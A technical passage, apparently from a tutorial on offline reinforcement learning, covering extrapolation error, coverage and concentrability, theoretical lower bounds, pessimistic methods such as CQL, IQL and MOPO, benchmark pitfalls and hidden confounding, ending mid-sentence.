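In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) use the term *extrapolation error* for unrealistic value estimates of unseen state-action pairs. They attribute it to missing data, to the small sample of next states for each action, and to training that gives most weight to whatever the record contains most often. One of their examples shows that the error can occur without noise or bad data. There are two states, A and B, and two actions, 0 and 1. Taking action 1 in state A earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. The best policy takes action 1 in A, which leads to B, and then action 0 in B, which leads back to A. The record contains only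 these two steps.

Fujimoto and colleagues apply an older method that estimates an action's value by averaging over recorded steps with that action, giving more weight to steps from similar states. The record is a perfect demonstration but has only one step per action, so the method gives each action the same value in both states. At $\gamma=0.99$ these values are 50.25 for action 1 and 49.75 for action 0, which are correct for the recorded state-action pairs. But the method also assigns 50.25 to action 1 in state B, a pair missing from the record, so the learned policy wrongly chooses action 1 there and receives no reward.

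Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, describe how such errors accumulate. Let $\zeta_k$ be the total error of the Q-function after round $k$, and $\delta_k$ the new error made in fitting that round's targets. Then

$$\zeta_k(s,a)\le\delta_k(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big]$$

Each round's error combines the previous round's error, slightly discounted, with a new error $\delta_k$. Training reduces $\delta_k$ only for recorded states and actions. For all others $\delta_k$ may be large, and the maximum over $a'$ can carry that error back into the values of recorded actions. Kumar and colleagues call this *bootstrapping error*, because training estimates on other estimates is called bootstrapping.

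An online learner eventually tries the actions it overrates, and the resulting data corrects the overestimates. Fujimoto and colleagues note that this may even be a useful form of exploration. In offline learning, an overestimate changes the policy, but the learner collects no new data, so the next round of training uses the same inflated value.

Levine and colleagues point out that Q-learning on a fixed dataset evaluates unfamiliar actions during training but never unfamiliar states, because every $s'$ in a target comes from the data. Unfamiliar states appear only when the policy is deployed, so an algorithm can have sound training targets and still fail in use.

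### Models that planning exploits

Another approach is to learn a model $T_\psi(s'\mid s,a)$ of the transition rule and then search for a policy that does well in simulation. Fitting the model is ordinary supervised learning, with no maximum in the targets. But the search picks the policy with the highest simulated return, which may be high because the policy is good or because it reaches states and actions where the model's errors inflate the return. For instance, a model fitted to records with few high doses might wrongly predict that a very high dose cures everyone, and a planner would then prescribe that dose. The simulation also uses the model's predicted states as inputs for the next step, so the model has to make predictions for unfamiliar states as well as unfamiliar actions.

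Levine and colleagues report a bound by Janner and colleagues on how far the real return $J(\pi)$ can fall below the return $J_\psi(\pi)$ that the model predicts:

$$J(\pi)\ge J_\psi(\pi)-\left[\frac{2\gamma\, r_{\max}(\epsilon_m+2\epsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{4\,r_{\max}\,\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward. The model error $\epsilon_m$ bounds the average distance between the learned transition rule and the true one at any time step. The policy difference $\epsilon_\pi$ bounds the distance between the new policy and the logging policy. Both use total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

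The fraction with $(1-\gamma)^2$ accounts for the accumulated effect of model error. It contains $\epsilon_\pi$ because a policy that departs further from the logging policy reaches states further from the data, where the model is more likely to be wrong. The other fraction accounts for the difference between the policies themselves. Since $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts like a horizon (100 steps when $\gamma=0.99$), model error is multiplied by roughly the square of the horizon, as in the imitation bound.

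Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that no policy can earn more than 100 in total. With $\epsilon_m=0.01$ and no difference between the policies, the bound allows a shortfall of 198, which is too large to be useful. With $\epsilon_m=0.0001$, the shortfall is at most about 2. If the policies then differ by 0.01, the bound rises to about 402, four times the most any policy could earn.

These figures are for the worst case, and results in practice have been better. According to Levine and colleagues, a model-based algorithm designed for online learning did reasonably well on standard offline tasks without modification, whereas an ordinary Q-function method failed to learn meaningful policies. The model-based algorithm simulates only short stretches that start from recorded states, so errors have less time to build up.

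### The experiments of 2018 and 2019

Fujimoto and colleagues showed how badly standard algorithms could fail in this setting. They used DDPG, which trains a Q-function together with a policy network to maximise it. The main task was to make a simulated one-legged robot hop forward. In each experiment, one DDPG agent produced the data, and another, starting from a fresh random network, trained on those data without acting. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

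| Experiment | Data for the second agent | Outcome for the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | All 1 million steps from the first agent's training, with large random noise in its actions | Worse than the first agent, with unstable value estimates |
| Concurrent | The same growing record that the first agent was training on, with less noise | Worse in every single trial, with diverging value estimates |
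| Imitation | 1 million steps from a fully trained expert | Failed to learn, with rapidly diverging value estimates |

The concurrent experiment is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data. They started with different networks, and only the first agent's actions generated the data. When the first agent overrated an action, it tried that action and corrected the estimate. The second agent could learn only from the first agent's trials, which did not test the second agent's own mistakes.

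The expert data contained almost no bad actions. The second agent soon switched to actions that the expert never took, because nothing in the data showed that they were bad. On two much simpler tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, DDPG did learn from just 5,000 steps of completely random actions.

Kumar and colleagues found a similar pattern with other algorithms. When they trained soft actor-critic, a widely used off-policy method, on expert data from a simulated running robot, the returns were negative while the estimated Q-values became enormous. The return first improved and then fell sharply as training continued, which Levine and colleagues call "unlearning". Larger datasets did not prevent this decline, even though it resembles overfitting. However, the extra data came from the same expert, so they added little information about the actions that the expert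 avoided.

Kumar and colleagues therefore also varied the policy that produced the data, using a random one, a partly trained one and a near-optimal one. TD3, a refinement of DDPG, often did well on the random data but failed on the near-optimal data. They attribute this to the random data containing every action. This fits the theory, although random and near-optimal data also differ in which states they contain.

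*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when all the data came from a single policy, even algorithms designed for fixed datasets failed to outperform that policy. But Levine and colleagues mention a Q-learning system that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts by robots, although further practice still improved it considerably. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they claim that standard algorithms are "incapable" of learning from data unrelated to their current policy, and their own results with random data contradict the claim.

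Most later offline methods include some protection against unseen actions, so these experiments are now mainly of historical interest as a test of algorithms. But the protection is incomplete, and in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) still warn that a policy trained offline can perform arbitrarily badly in the real environment. They trained two newer algorithms on expert data from a simulated swimming robot and found that a different random seed could significantly change the outcome, even with the same algorithm and settings.

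### What limits newer methods

The early studies suggested that the way to improve offline learning was to learn better Q-functions. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested this against two alternatives in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* The weak point might instead be *policy extraction*, the step that turns a Q-function into a policy, or the policy's behavior in new states when deployed.

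Researchers separated the effects of value learning and policy extraction by training the Q-function and the policy on different amounts of data and checking which amount affected performance more. They tested three ways of learning values with three ways of extracting a policy in eight simulated environments, totaling 15,488 training runs.

One common extraction method, AWR, copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those with high estimated value. Another, DDPG+BC, adjusts the policy towards higher Q-values while penalising it for moving away from the recorded actions. DDPG+BC did as well as AWR or better in 15 of 16 settings. On a walking task with varied, low-quality data, switching from AWR to DDPG+BC raised the score from 99 to 191. Changing the value-learning method as well raised it only to 193. Park and colleagues explain that AWR can only blend actions that are already in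 the data, and that a few highly weighted examples can dominate its training, since a weight of $e^{10}$ counts almost 3,000 times as much as a weight of $e^2$.

The exception was a large maze in which a simulated four-legged robot gets a reward only at the goal. One value-learning method scored 0 there with every extraction method, while another scored between 12 and 24, so the quality of the Q-function mattered.

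This is compatible with the earlier diagnosis, because Park and colleagues had already removed the feedback that made values diverge in 2019. They deliberately chose methods that learn values without involving the policy, and the two they used on ordinary tasks compute their targets only from recorded actions. The extracted policy can still select an overrated action, but the error does not feed back into the training targets. In the example with ten actions, selecting once gives a bias of 1.54, compared with 152 when the selection is repeated in every backup.

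*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on these results but recommends training the policy only to imitate the data. It argues that training the policy to maximise the Q-function at the same time amplifies the Q-function's errors and forces a trade-off between the two aims. To act, the system samples several actions from the policy and takes the one with the highest Q-value. Park and colleagues had tested a method of this kind, and it usually came second to DDPG+BC, though it did best in the large maze with the better value-learning method. Sampling more actions also increases overestimation. If the actions are equally good and the Q-function's errors are independent and standard normal, the chosen action's value is overestimated by 1.54 on average with ten samples and by 2.5 with 100. And if good actions are missing from the data or extremely rare,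 the policy will hardly ever suggest them, which limits how well the system can do.

To study behaviour in new states, Park and colleagues also took policies trained offline on six tasks, continued training them online, and measured how far their actions were from an expert's. In many tasks, online training brought the policy closer to the expert only in the states it visited, and the distance in states from the original dataset often did not change. The distance in the states the policy visited was also the best predictor of its return. So these policies had already learned most of what they could about the recorded states, and did badly mainly in the states their own actions led to. Ross and colleagues had described the same problem for imitation.

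The Q-function can also generalise badly. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a fundamental bottleneck in tasks where the agent must reach a given goal. In a maze, a spot separated from the goal by a wall may be close in a straight line but a long walk away. Several standard methods overestimated the value of such spots. A network architecture with a more suitable built-in bias gave much more accurate values. Park and colleagues also found that value learning mattered most in a similar maze task, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

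Park and colleagues note that no method can guarantee good actions in states far from the recorded data without either wider coverage or assumptions about structure. Causal knowledge could supply such assumptions, for example by showing which features of a new state affect the outcome. But the maze result shows that a network's design can also provide useful structure, without a causal graph.

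## Checking coverage and keeping the policy close to the data

Coverage can be measured as the ratio of how often a policy would encounter a case to how often that case appears in the data. Most guarantees for offline learning require this ratio to be small, but a small ratio is not enough. Practical methods therefore also keep the new policy close to the recorded actions or lower the estimated value of unfamiliar actions.

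### Measuring coverage

Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of the record in which the state is $s$ and the action is $a$. The *concentrability coefficient* of a policy $\pi$ is the largest factor by which $\pi$ would visit any state-action pair more often than the record does:

$$C_\pi=\max_{t,s,a}\frac{d_t^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

It is infinite if the policy would ever take an action, in a state it reaches, that the record lacks. In the invented vasopressin figures, doctors treated 10% of mild cases and 60% of severe ones. Two simple policies then have these ratios:

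| Case | Share of record | Treat everyone | Ratio | Treat only severe cases | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, drug | 5% | 50% | 10 | 0% | 0 |
| Mild, no drug | 45% | 0% | 0 | 50% | 1.1 |
| Severe, drug | 30% | 50% | 1.7 | 50% | 1.7 |
| Severe, no drug | 20% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The coefficient $C$ is 10 for treating everyone and 1.7 for treating only severe cases. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) proves an error bound that grows with $\sqrt{C/n}$ for $n$ records. By that bound, the first policy needs about six times as many patients as the second for the same accuracy.

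The ratios can multiply over several steps. Suppose patients reach a state only if they get the drug in three successive hours, and doctors give it with probability 0.1 each hour. A policy that always gives the drug would reach that state 1,000 times as often as the doctors did, and the records of 3,608 patients would contain about four examples of it. The ratio is smaller if patients can also reach the state in other ways.

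*All-policy coverage* means that $C_\pi$ stays below some bound for every policy. *A Tutorial* explains how demanding this is. In Go, almost every position can be reached by some policy, and a record spread evenly over all positions would have a coefficient that grows with their number. *Single-policy coverage* requires the bound for only one good policy, which is closer to what a record of human driving offers. The learner can then hope to match that policy, but has no guarantee of finding a better one.

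Nobody can check coverage of the best policy without knowing what it is, but anyone can count the records that match a candidate policy.

These ratios treat every state-action pair as separate, although a model can often generalise from one to another. Xie and colleagues therefore use a different measure, which later papers call the *Bellman shift coefficient*. The Bellman error of a function $f$ is the gap between $f(s,a)$ and the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with $f$ put in, written $\mathcal T^\pi f$. For a class $\mathcal F$ of candidate Q-functions and a distribution $\nu$, usually the one that $\pi$ would produce,

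$$\mathscr C(\nu;\mu,\mathcal F,\pi)=\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac{\mathbb E_\nu\big[(f-\mathcal T^\pi f)^2\big]}{\mathbb E_\mu\big[(f-\mathcal T^\pi f)^2\big]}$$

The coefficient is small if any candidate that fits the Bellman equation well on the record must also fit it well on the states and actions the new policy visits. It never exceeds the largest ratio of $\nu$ to $\mu$, and it can be much smaller. Suppose we know the death rates without vasopressin and that the drug lowers the risk by the same unknown amount in mild and severe cases. A candidate's error is then the same for every treated patient, and these patients make up 35% of the record. For a policy of treating everyone, the coefficient is $1/0.35\approx 2.9$ instead of 10.

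The smaller number depends on an assumption that does not hold in the invented figures, because the drug lowers the death rate by 5 points in mild cases and 10 in severe ones. In a real case, knowledge of how a drug works could justify such an assumption. This is one way causal knowledge can make up for missing records.

### Why coverage and a correct value function are not enough

In supervised learning, a linear model needs only two things to learn from a reasonable amount of data. The true function must be linear in the model's *features*, the list of $d$ numbers that describes each input, and the data must vary in every direction of feature space. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that the same two conditions do not suffice for offline reinforcement learning, even if the Q-function of every policy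 is exactly linear. Estimating the value of a policy can take on the order of $(d/2)^H$ records, where $H$ is the number of steps. Their example works as follows, with $m=d/2$:

1. Each time step has $m$ ordinary states and one special state. The record contains only the ordinary states, and their features cover all $d$ directions evenly.
2. Action 1 leads from any state to the special state of the next step. Ordinary states pay nothing before the last step, so taking action 1 in one of them is worth exactly as much as being in the next special state.
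3. The features of a special state are the sum of the features of the $m$ ordinary states under action 1, divided by $\sqrt m$. Because values are linear in the features, the special state is worth $\sqrt m$ times as much as action 1 in an ordinary state of the same step.
4. So each step back in time multiplies the value by $\sqrt m$. If the ordinary states pay $r_0$ on average at the last step, the special state at the start is worth $r_0\,m^{H/2}$.

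With 20 features and 10 steps, the multiplier is 100,000, so an average final reward of 0.00001 gives a starting value of 1, and an average of 0 gives 0. Each recorded final reward is either +1 or −1, so telling these averages apart takes around ten billion records.

In this example, about 68% of that starting value is the reward received directly in the first special state. That state's features are a combination of recorded features, but the state itself does not appear in the data, so its concentrability coefficient is infinite.

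Wang and colleagues also give a bound on the squared error. It includes a product of one factor per step, where each factor measures how far the features of the next states and actions differ from the recorded ones. The bound keeps the error manageable only if these factors are very close to 1. If each factor is 1.1, the product over 100 steps is nearly 14,000.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) shows that these problems can arise even when the record covers every state that any policy can reach. In its example, the coefficient is at most 16, and the learner has only two candidate Q-functions to choose between, one of which is correct for every policy.

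The learner makes a single choice. Action 1 gives a known payoff. Action 2 leads to a random member of a large set of "planted" states, each of which leads to a win with some fixed probability and otherwise to a loss. The record also contains "unplanted" states, which no policy can reach and which carry no mark to tell them apart. These lead either to a loss or to a third outcome, whose reward the record omits. There are two possible worlds:

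| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of a win from a planted state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of the third outcome from an unplanted state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Wins among all recorded steps from intermediate states | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Third outcomes among the same steps | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The known payoff is worth as much as a 3/8 chance of winning, so action 2 is right in World 2 and wrong in World 1. But the overall frequencies are the same in both worlds. Repeated visits to the same state would help tell the worlds apart, because two visits both end in a win with probability 1/32 in World 1 and 1/16 in World 2. When there are far more states than records, repeats are rare. Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs a number of records at least proportional to the cube root of the number of states.

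The bound grows with the cube root of the number of states, so a billion states would call for only about a thousand records, up to a constant. But when the states are camera images or combinations of lab values, their number has no useful limit, so the bound can keep growing.

Extra data causes the trouble here. *A Tutorial* gives the example of a cleaning robot that someone has placed on a shelf it could never reach by itself. Restricting the record to steps that some policy could produce doesn't completely remove the problem. In a second result, Foster and colleagues show that the number of records must still grow either with the number of states or exponentially with the coverage coefficient or the horizon.

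### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

One option is to assume *Bellman completeness*, which means that applying the Bellman update to any function in the model's function class gives another function in that class. Each round of training then has a target that the model can represent exactly.

Completeness is a stronger assumption than it looks, because adding a candidate to a class can break it. Take one state with one action, a reward of 1 at every step and $\gamma=0.5$, so that the true value is 2. A class that contains only the number 2 is complete, because $1+0.5\times 2=2$. If we add the candidate 0, the class still contains the true value, but the update of 0 is 1, which is not in the class. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) makes the general point that a richer class can violate completeness more severely. A bigger network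 therefore may not fix the problem, although one flexible enough to represent every possible update would be complete.

*A Tutorial* collects the combinations of assumptions that theorists have settled as either enough or not enough for offline reinforcement learning. A combination is enough if some algorithm can succeed without needing an unmanageable amount of data when the horizon is long or there are many states.

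| Assumption about values or environment | What the record covers | Form of the record | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every policy's Q-function is linear | All feature directions | Any | No |
| The class contains every policy's Q-function | All policies | Any | No |
| Every policy's Q-function is linear | All policies | Complete trajectories | Yes |
| Bellman completeness | All policies | Any | Yes |
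| Linear Markov decision process | One good policy | Complete trajectories | Yes |
| Bellman completeness, with linear deterministic rewards | One good policy | Any | Yes |
| The class contains one policy's Q-function | One good policy | Complete trajectories | No |

In a *linear Markov decision process*, the transition probabilities and rewards are linear in known features. This assumption, like those of a causal model, is about the environment's mechanism, but it doesn't require a graph.

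Complete trajectories help because they provide several real steps in place of one step plus an estimate, and because they cannot start in an unreachable state. This is another reason to keep whole hospital stays together. But the guarantee for complete trajectories requires a very large number of them, around $C^4H^7d^4/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With a coefficient $C$ of 2, $H = 10$ steps, $d = 10$ features and an allowed error $\varepsilon$ of 1 out of a possible 10, that is 1.6 trillion trajectories.

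So these results are of little use for planning how much data to collect. They are more useful for diagnosing failures. If training fails on a dataset with good coverage, the Q-function class may be unable to represent its own targets, and more data or tuning may not fix that.

### Pessimism with a guarantee

With single-policy coverage, parts of the record will be thin, and a learner that trusts all its estimates equally will be drawn to lucky ones. Jin and colleagues correct for this with *pessimistic value iteration*. The algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step it does the following:

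1. It estimates the reward plus the value of the next state for every state and action.
2. It subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_t(s,a)$, which is large where the record has little data.
3. It limits the result to the range of possible returns, and picks the action with the highest remaining value.

The penalty must be an *uncertainty quantifier*, which means that with high probability it is at least as large as the estimation error for every state, action and step at once. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies

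$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le 2\sum_{t}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_t(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. The average on the right runs only over the states and actions that the best policy would visit. Poor data about bad actions does no harm, because the penalty keeps the learner away from them.

In one example, the record contains one action 400 times and another only once. Rewards for both have a standard deviation of 1, and their true means are 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. A learner that compares the raw averages picks the worse action 42% of the time. If it first subtracts two standard errors from each average, it does so only 1.8% of the time. But if the rare action's true mean is 1.5, making it the better action, the raw comparison picks it 82% of the time and the pessimistic one only 16%. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the penalty on the best action is large.

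For linear Markov decision processes, Jin and colleagues give a penalty that provably works, and show that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. If the data cover the best policy well, the gap between the learned policy's performance and the best policy's shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trajectories. No comparable penalty is known for neural networks in general.

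Subtracting a penalty at every state and every step can also be needlessly harsh. Xie and colleagues instead consider all the Q-functions that roughly satisfy the Bellman equation on the record, take the one that gives the policy its lowest value at the start, and choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{f\in\mathcal F_\pi} f(s_0,\pi)$$

Here $\mathcal F_\pi$ is the set of Q-functions that fit. The uncertain estimates at different steps must now come from one Q-function, so they can't all take their worst values independently. Searching over all policies this way is too slow in practice, but Xie and colleagues also give a faster version with a somewhat weaker guarantee.

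### Methods that stay near the record

The methods that people run on large records borrow these ideas and give up most of the guarantees.

**Restricting the actions.** Fujimoto, Meger and Precup proposed the first well-known remedy, BCQ, together with their failure experiments. It fits a model $\hat\beta(a\mid s)$ of the logging policy and lets the maximum in the training target range only over actions that this model considers plausible. A version for a finite list of actions uses the target

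$$r+\gamma\max_{a':\ \hat\beta(a'\mid s')>\,c\,\max_b\hat\beta(b\mid s')}Q(s',a')$$

where $c$ is a cut-off. The method assumes that the model of the logging policy is accurate and that good actions are common enough to pass. For mild patients in the invented figures, withholding the drug has probability 0.9 and giving it 0.1. A cut-off of 0.3 therefore forbids the drug, even though the record may contain thousands of treated mild patients, all of whom may have done well.

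**TD3+BC.** In *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto and Gu (2021) keep an ordinary online algorithm, TD3, and add one term that rewards imitation:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-(\pi(s)-a)^2\Big]$$

The two parts do the same jobs as in DDPG+BC, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The only other change is rescaling the state variables. The resulting algorithm matched the best methods then available in less than half the computing time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses it to explain the basic trade-off of offline learning.

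TD3 trains two Q-functions and uses the smaller value in its targets. *A Tutorial* points out that the smaller of two numbers equals their average minus half their difference, so taking the smaller value works as a rough uncertainty penalty.

The imitation term is based on the assumption that actions close to recorded ones are safe. If half the doctors give a dose of 0 and the other half give a dose of 1, the average squared distance to the recorded doses is smallest at 0.5, which no doctor tried. The term also pulls the policy equally hard towards good and bad recorded actions, so it needs a small weight when many of the recorded actions were bad. It needs a large weight when the data cover only a narrow range of actions.

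**Conservative Q-learning.** Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave the policy free and change the Q-function. Their method, CQL, lowers the values of actions that the new policy $\pi$ prefers and raises those of recorded actions, while still fitting the usual targets $y$:

$$\min_Q\ \alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

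If $Q$ is a complete table, setting the derivative to zero shows what one round does:

$$Q(s,a)=y(s,a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

For a policy that always gives vasopressin, this lowers the drug's estimated value by $9\alpha$ in mild patients, 10% of whom doctors treated, and by $0.67\alpha$ in severe patients, 60% of whom they treated. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues prove that with a large enough $\alpha$, the policy's estimated value does not exceed its true value. The basic proof assumes an exact table and a record that contains every action in every recorded state, though they extend it to some neural networks. On many benchmark tasks, CQL reached two to five times the return of earlier methods.

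CQL's penalty depends on an action's share of the records, not on the number of records. Ten thousand treated mild patients give a precise estimate of the drug's effect, but with a 10% share the penalty is still $9\alpha$. The theory allows a smaller $\alpha$ as the record grows, but the user has to choose it. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that CQL did worse on two simulated walking robots as the share of random data mixed with expert data rose, which is likely a symptom of excessive pessimism. If the expert's action drops from half of the records to a tenth, the penalty on always taking it grows from $\alpha$ to $9\alpha$. A larger random share can also mean fewer expert examples, so the penalty may not explain the whole decline.

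**Implicit Q-learning.** This method, IQL, dates from 2021 and never asks for the value of an unrecorded action during training. It fits a state value $V$ to the Q-values of recorded actions with a lopsided squared error, and then uses $V$ in the targets for $Q$:

$$\min_V\ \mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\Big[w\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big],\qquad w=\begin{cases}\tau & \text{if } Q(s,a)\ge V(s)\\ 1-\tau & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

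$$\min_Q\ \mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\Big[\big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

With $\tau=0.5$, $V$ is the average value of the recorded actions. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best recorded action. The policy then comes from weighted imitation, the extraction step that Park and colleagues found limiting.

IQL assumes that good actions are reasonably common in the record. Suppose the recorded actions in a state are worth either 0 or 1. With $\tau=0.9$ and equal numbers of each, $V$ is 0.9. If only a tenth of the records contain the good action, $V$ falls to 0.5, so IQL undervalues states where the logging policy rarely took the good action. Raising $\tau$ helps, but it also makes $V$ depend more on overestimated Q-values.

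**Penalties on a learned model.** MOPO, from 2020, trains a policy inside a learned model of the environment, but with a reduced reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

MOPO trains several networks, each of which predicts a range of next states, and takes the widest predicted range as the uncertainty $u$. If the networks predict a reward of 10 for an overdose but the penalty $\lambda u$ is 12, the planner avoids it. Where uncertainty is low, MOPO can also move further from the recorded data than the other methods, for example by joining the first half of one recorded route to the second half of another.

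The return in the penalised simulation is guaranteed to be no higher than the real return only if $u$ bounds the model's real error, and nothing ensures that it does. Where there is no data, the predicted range is itself an extrapolation, and networks fitted to the same record may all make the same error with high confidence.

None of these methods corrects for hidden confounding. An action with thousands of records can have a wrong estimated value because of confounding and still receive only a small penalty.

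### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that some of these algorithms do well even when trained on wrong rewards. They replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true reward multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, including CQL and IQL. On several datasets for a simulated hopping robot, agents trained on wrong rewards hopped better than both the logging policy and a policy trained only to imitate it. In a few cases they also beat agents trained on the true reward.

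The explanation depends on both the algorithm's pessimism and the way people collect data. The simulator stops an episode when the robot falls, so the long episodes in the data are mostly good ones. When Li and colleagues trained with wrong rewards, they removed the final step before each stop. This left the algorithm with no record of what follows a fall, and a pessimistic algorithm assumes the worst about anything missing from its data.

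Suppose every recorded reward is 0 and the algorithm assigns a value of −100 to any future the record doesn't cover. At $\gamma=0.99$, leaving the record after 50 steps is worth about −61, and never leaving it is worth 0. Maximising this value keeps the robot upright even though the rewards don't penalise falling. Simple imitation doesn't look ahead in this way, because it copies recorded actions even when they lead towards the end of the record. Li and colleagues call the tendency to stay within the record a *survival instinct*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm will approximately maximise whatever reward it is given, subject to staying within the record in the long run. Their proof covers MOPO and several other methods.

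The effect depends on the data and the algorithm. For a simulated running robot, the "half-cheetah", every episode lasts exactly 1,000 steps, and agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. Agents trained on data from a mixture of policies also needed the true reward, because an agent can stay close to such data in many ways, some of them bad. CQL with wrong rewards failed almost completely on a walking robot whose data had a strong bias towards good long episodes, while two provably pessimistic methods did well on some of the same data.

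Li and colleagues conclude that offline learning is inherently safe if the record contains only safe states and some policy can stay among them. They tested this on safety tasks by deleting all unsafe steps and training ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The results were comparable to those of the best specialised methods, except on one group of tasks where the agents still committed many safety violations.

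They also warn that the bias in a dataset can conflict with what the user wants. Hospital records are a plausible example. A stay in intensive care ends when the patient dies or recovers and leaves. An algorithm that treated both endings as unknown would favour treatments that keep patients in intensive care, so the data must mark discharge as a good outcome.

### Reading benchmark scores

The usual benchmark for these methods, D4RL, includes the hopping, walking and running robots above. Its scores put a random policy at 0 and an expert at 100. Because of the survival instinct, a high score does not prove that an algorithm made good use of the reward. Li and colleagues suggest training each algorithm with wrong rewards as well, and they turn the worst of the three resulting returns into a measure of how much the dataset helps:

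$$\text{bias}=\frac{J^*}{\max\{J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{negative}}),\,0\}}$$

If the best possible return $J^*$ is 100, the measure is 5 when the worst wrong-reward agent earns 80 and 1.25 when it earns 20. In the first case, a score of 85 is very little evidence that a new method works.

An average score also hides unreliable behaviour. Fujimoto and Gu ran each trained policy for ten episodes and compared its worst score with its average. Policies trained online varied little, but all the offline methods they tested, including their own, sometimes did far worse than their average. The score depended on exactly when training stopped. Someone training online can return to an earlier version of the policy, but someone training offline may get only one attempt.

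Tuning can also inflate benchmark results. When Fujimoto and Gu removed the smaller implementation changes from CQL and a related method, performance dropped sharply on many tasks. They suspect the developers chose these changes with the benchmark in mind. Someone who has only hospital records has no simulator for testing such changes.

As of 2026, no method for offline training followed by online practice is best in all environments, so Bozkurt and colleagues treat the choice of algorithm as one more setting to tune. The algorithms they use include CalQL, which adjusts CQL so that its value estimates suit later online practice, and ReBRAC, from *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which adds later design choices to TD3+BC. In their simulated robot tasks, switching between several pretrained policies as results came in worked better than committing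 to one in advance.

Wrong-reward controls matter for newer work too. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) learns a reward from people's choices between pairs of recorded trajectories, and reports strong results on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, after as few as ten choices. Li and colleagues found, on their own Meta-World data, that agents with useless rewards often did as well as imitation or better. *OPRIDE* may well learn efficiently, but the number of choices is hard to interpret without a zero-reward score on *OPRIDE*'s dataset.

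### Coverage in preference training of language models

The same coverage condition applies to language models that learn from human preferences. Direct preference optimisation, a common method, trains on a fixed set of comparisons between pairs of answers, and its loss depends only on how the model's probabilities for the two compared answers have changed relative to the original model. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, which the original model gives equally often, and people have compared only A and B. A model that gives them with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% has the same loss as one with 30%, 10% and 60%, because A is three times as likely as B in both. Yet the second model mostly gives an answer that nobody has judged. If training used fresh samples from the second model, C would appear often, so a penalty for drifting from the original model could discourage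 it and a person could rate it. If a learned reward model rates C instead, and it too was trained only on comparisons of A and B, its score for C is a guess. Yang and colleagues note that policies easily over-optimise such learned rewards, so fresh samples help most when people also judge them.

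## Checking the data for hidden causes of the logged actions

Coverage and pessimism deal with actions that appear too rarely in the record. Even a record with thousands of examples of every action can be misleading if whoever chose the actions relied on unrecorded information that also affects the outcome. Such an unrecorded variable is a *hidden confounder*.

### A large record that points the wrong way

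Suppose doctors decide once per patient whether to give a treatment. The figures are invented.

| Illness | Share of patients | Treated | Survive with treatment | Survive without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50% | 90% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Mild | 50% | 10% | 0.95 | 0.85 |

The treatment helps both groups. But the record lists only who got it and who survived, and 90% of the treated patients were severely ill, as against 10% of the untreated. The recorded survival rates are therefore

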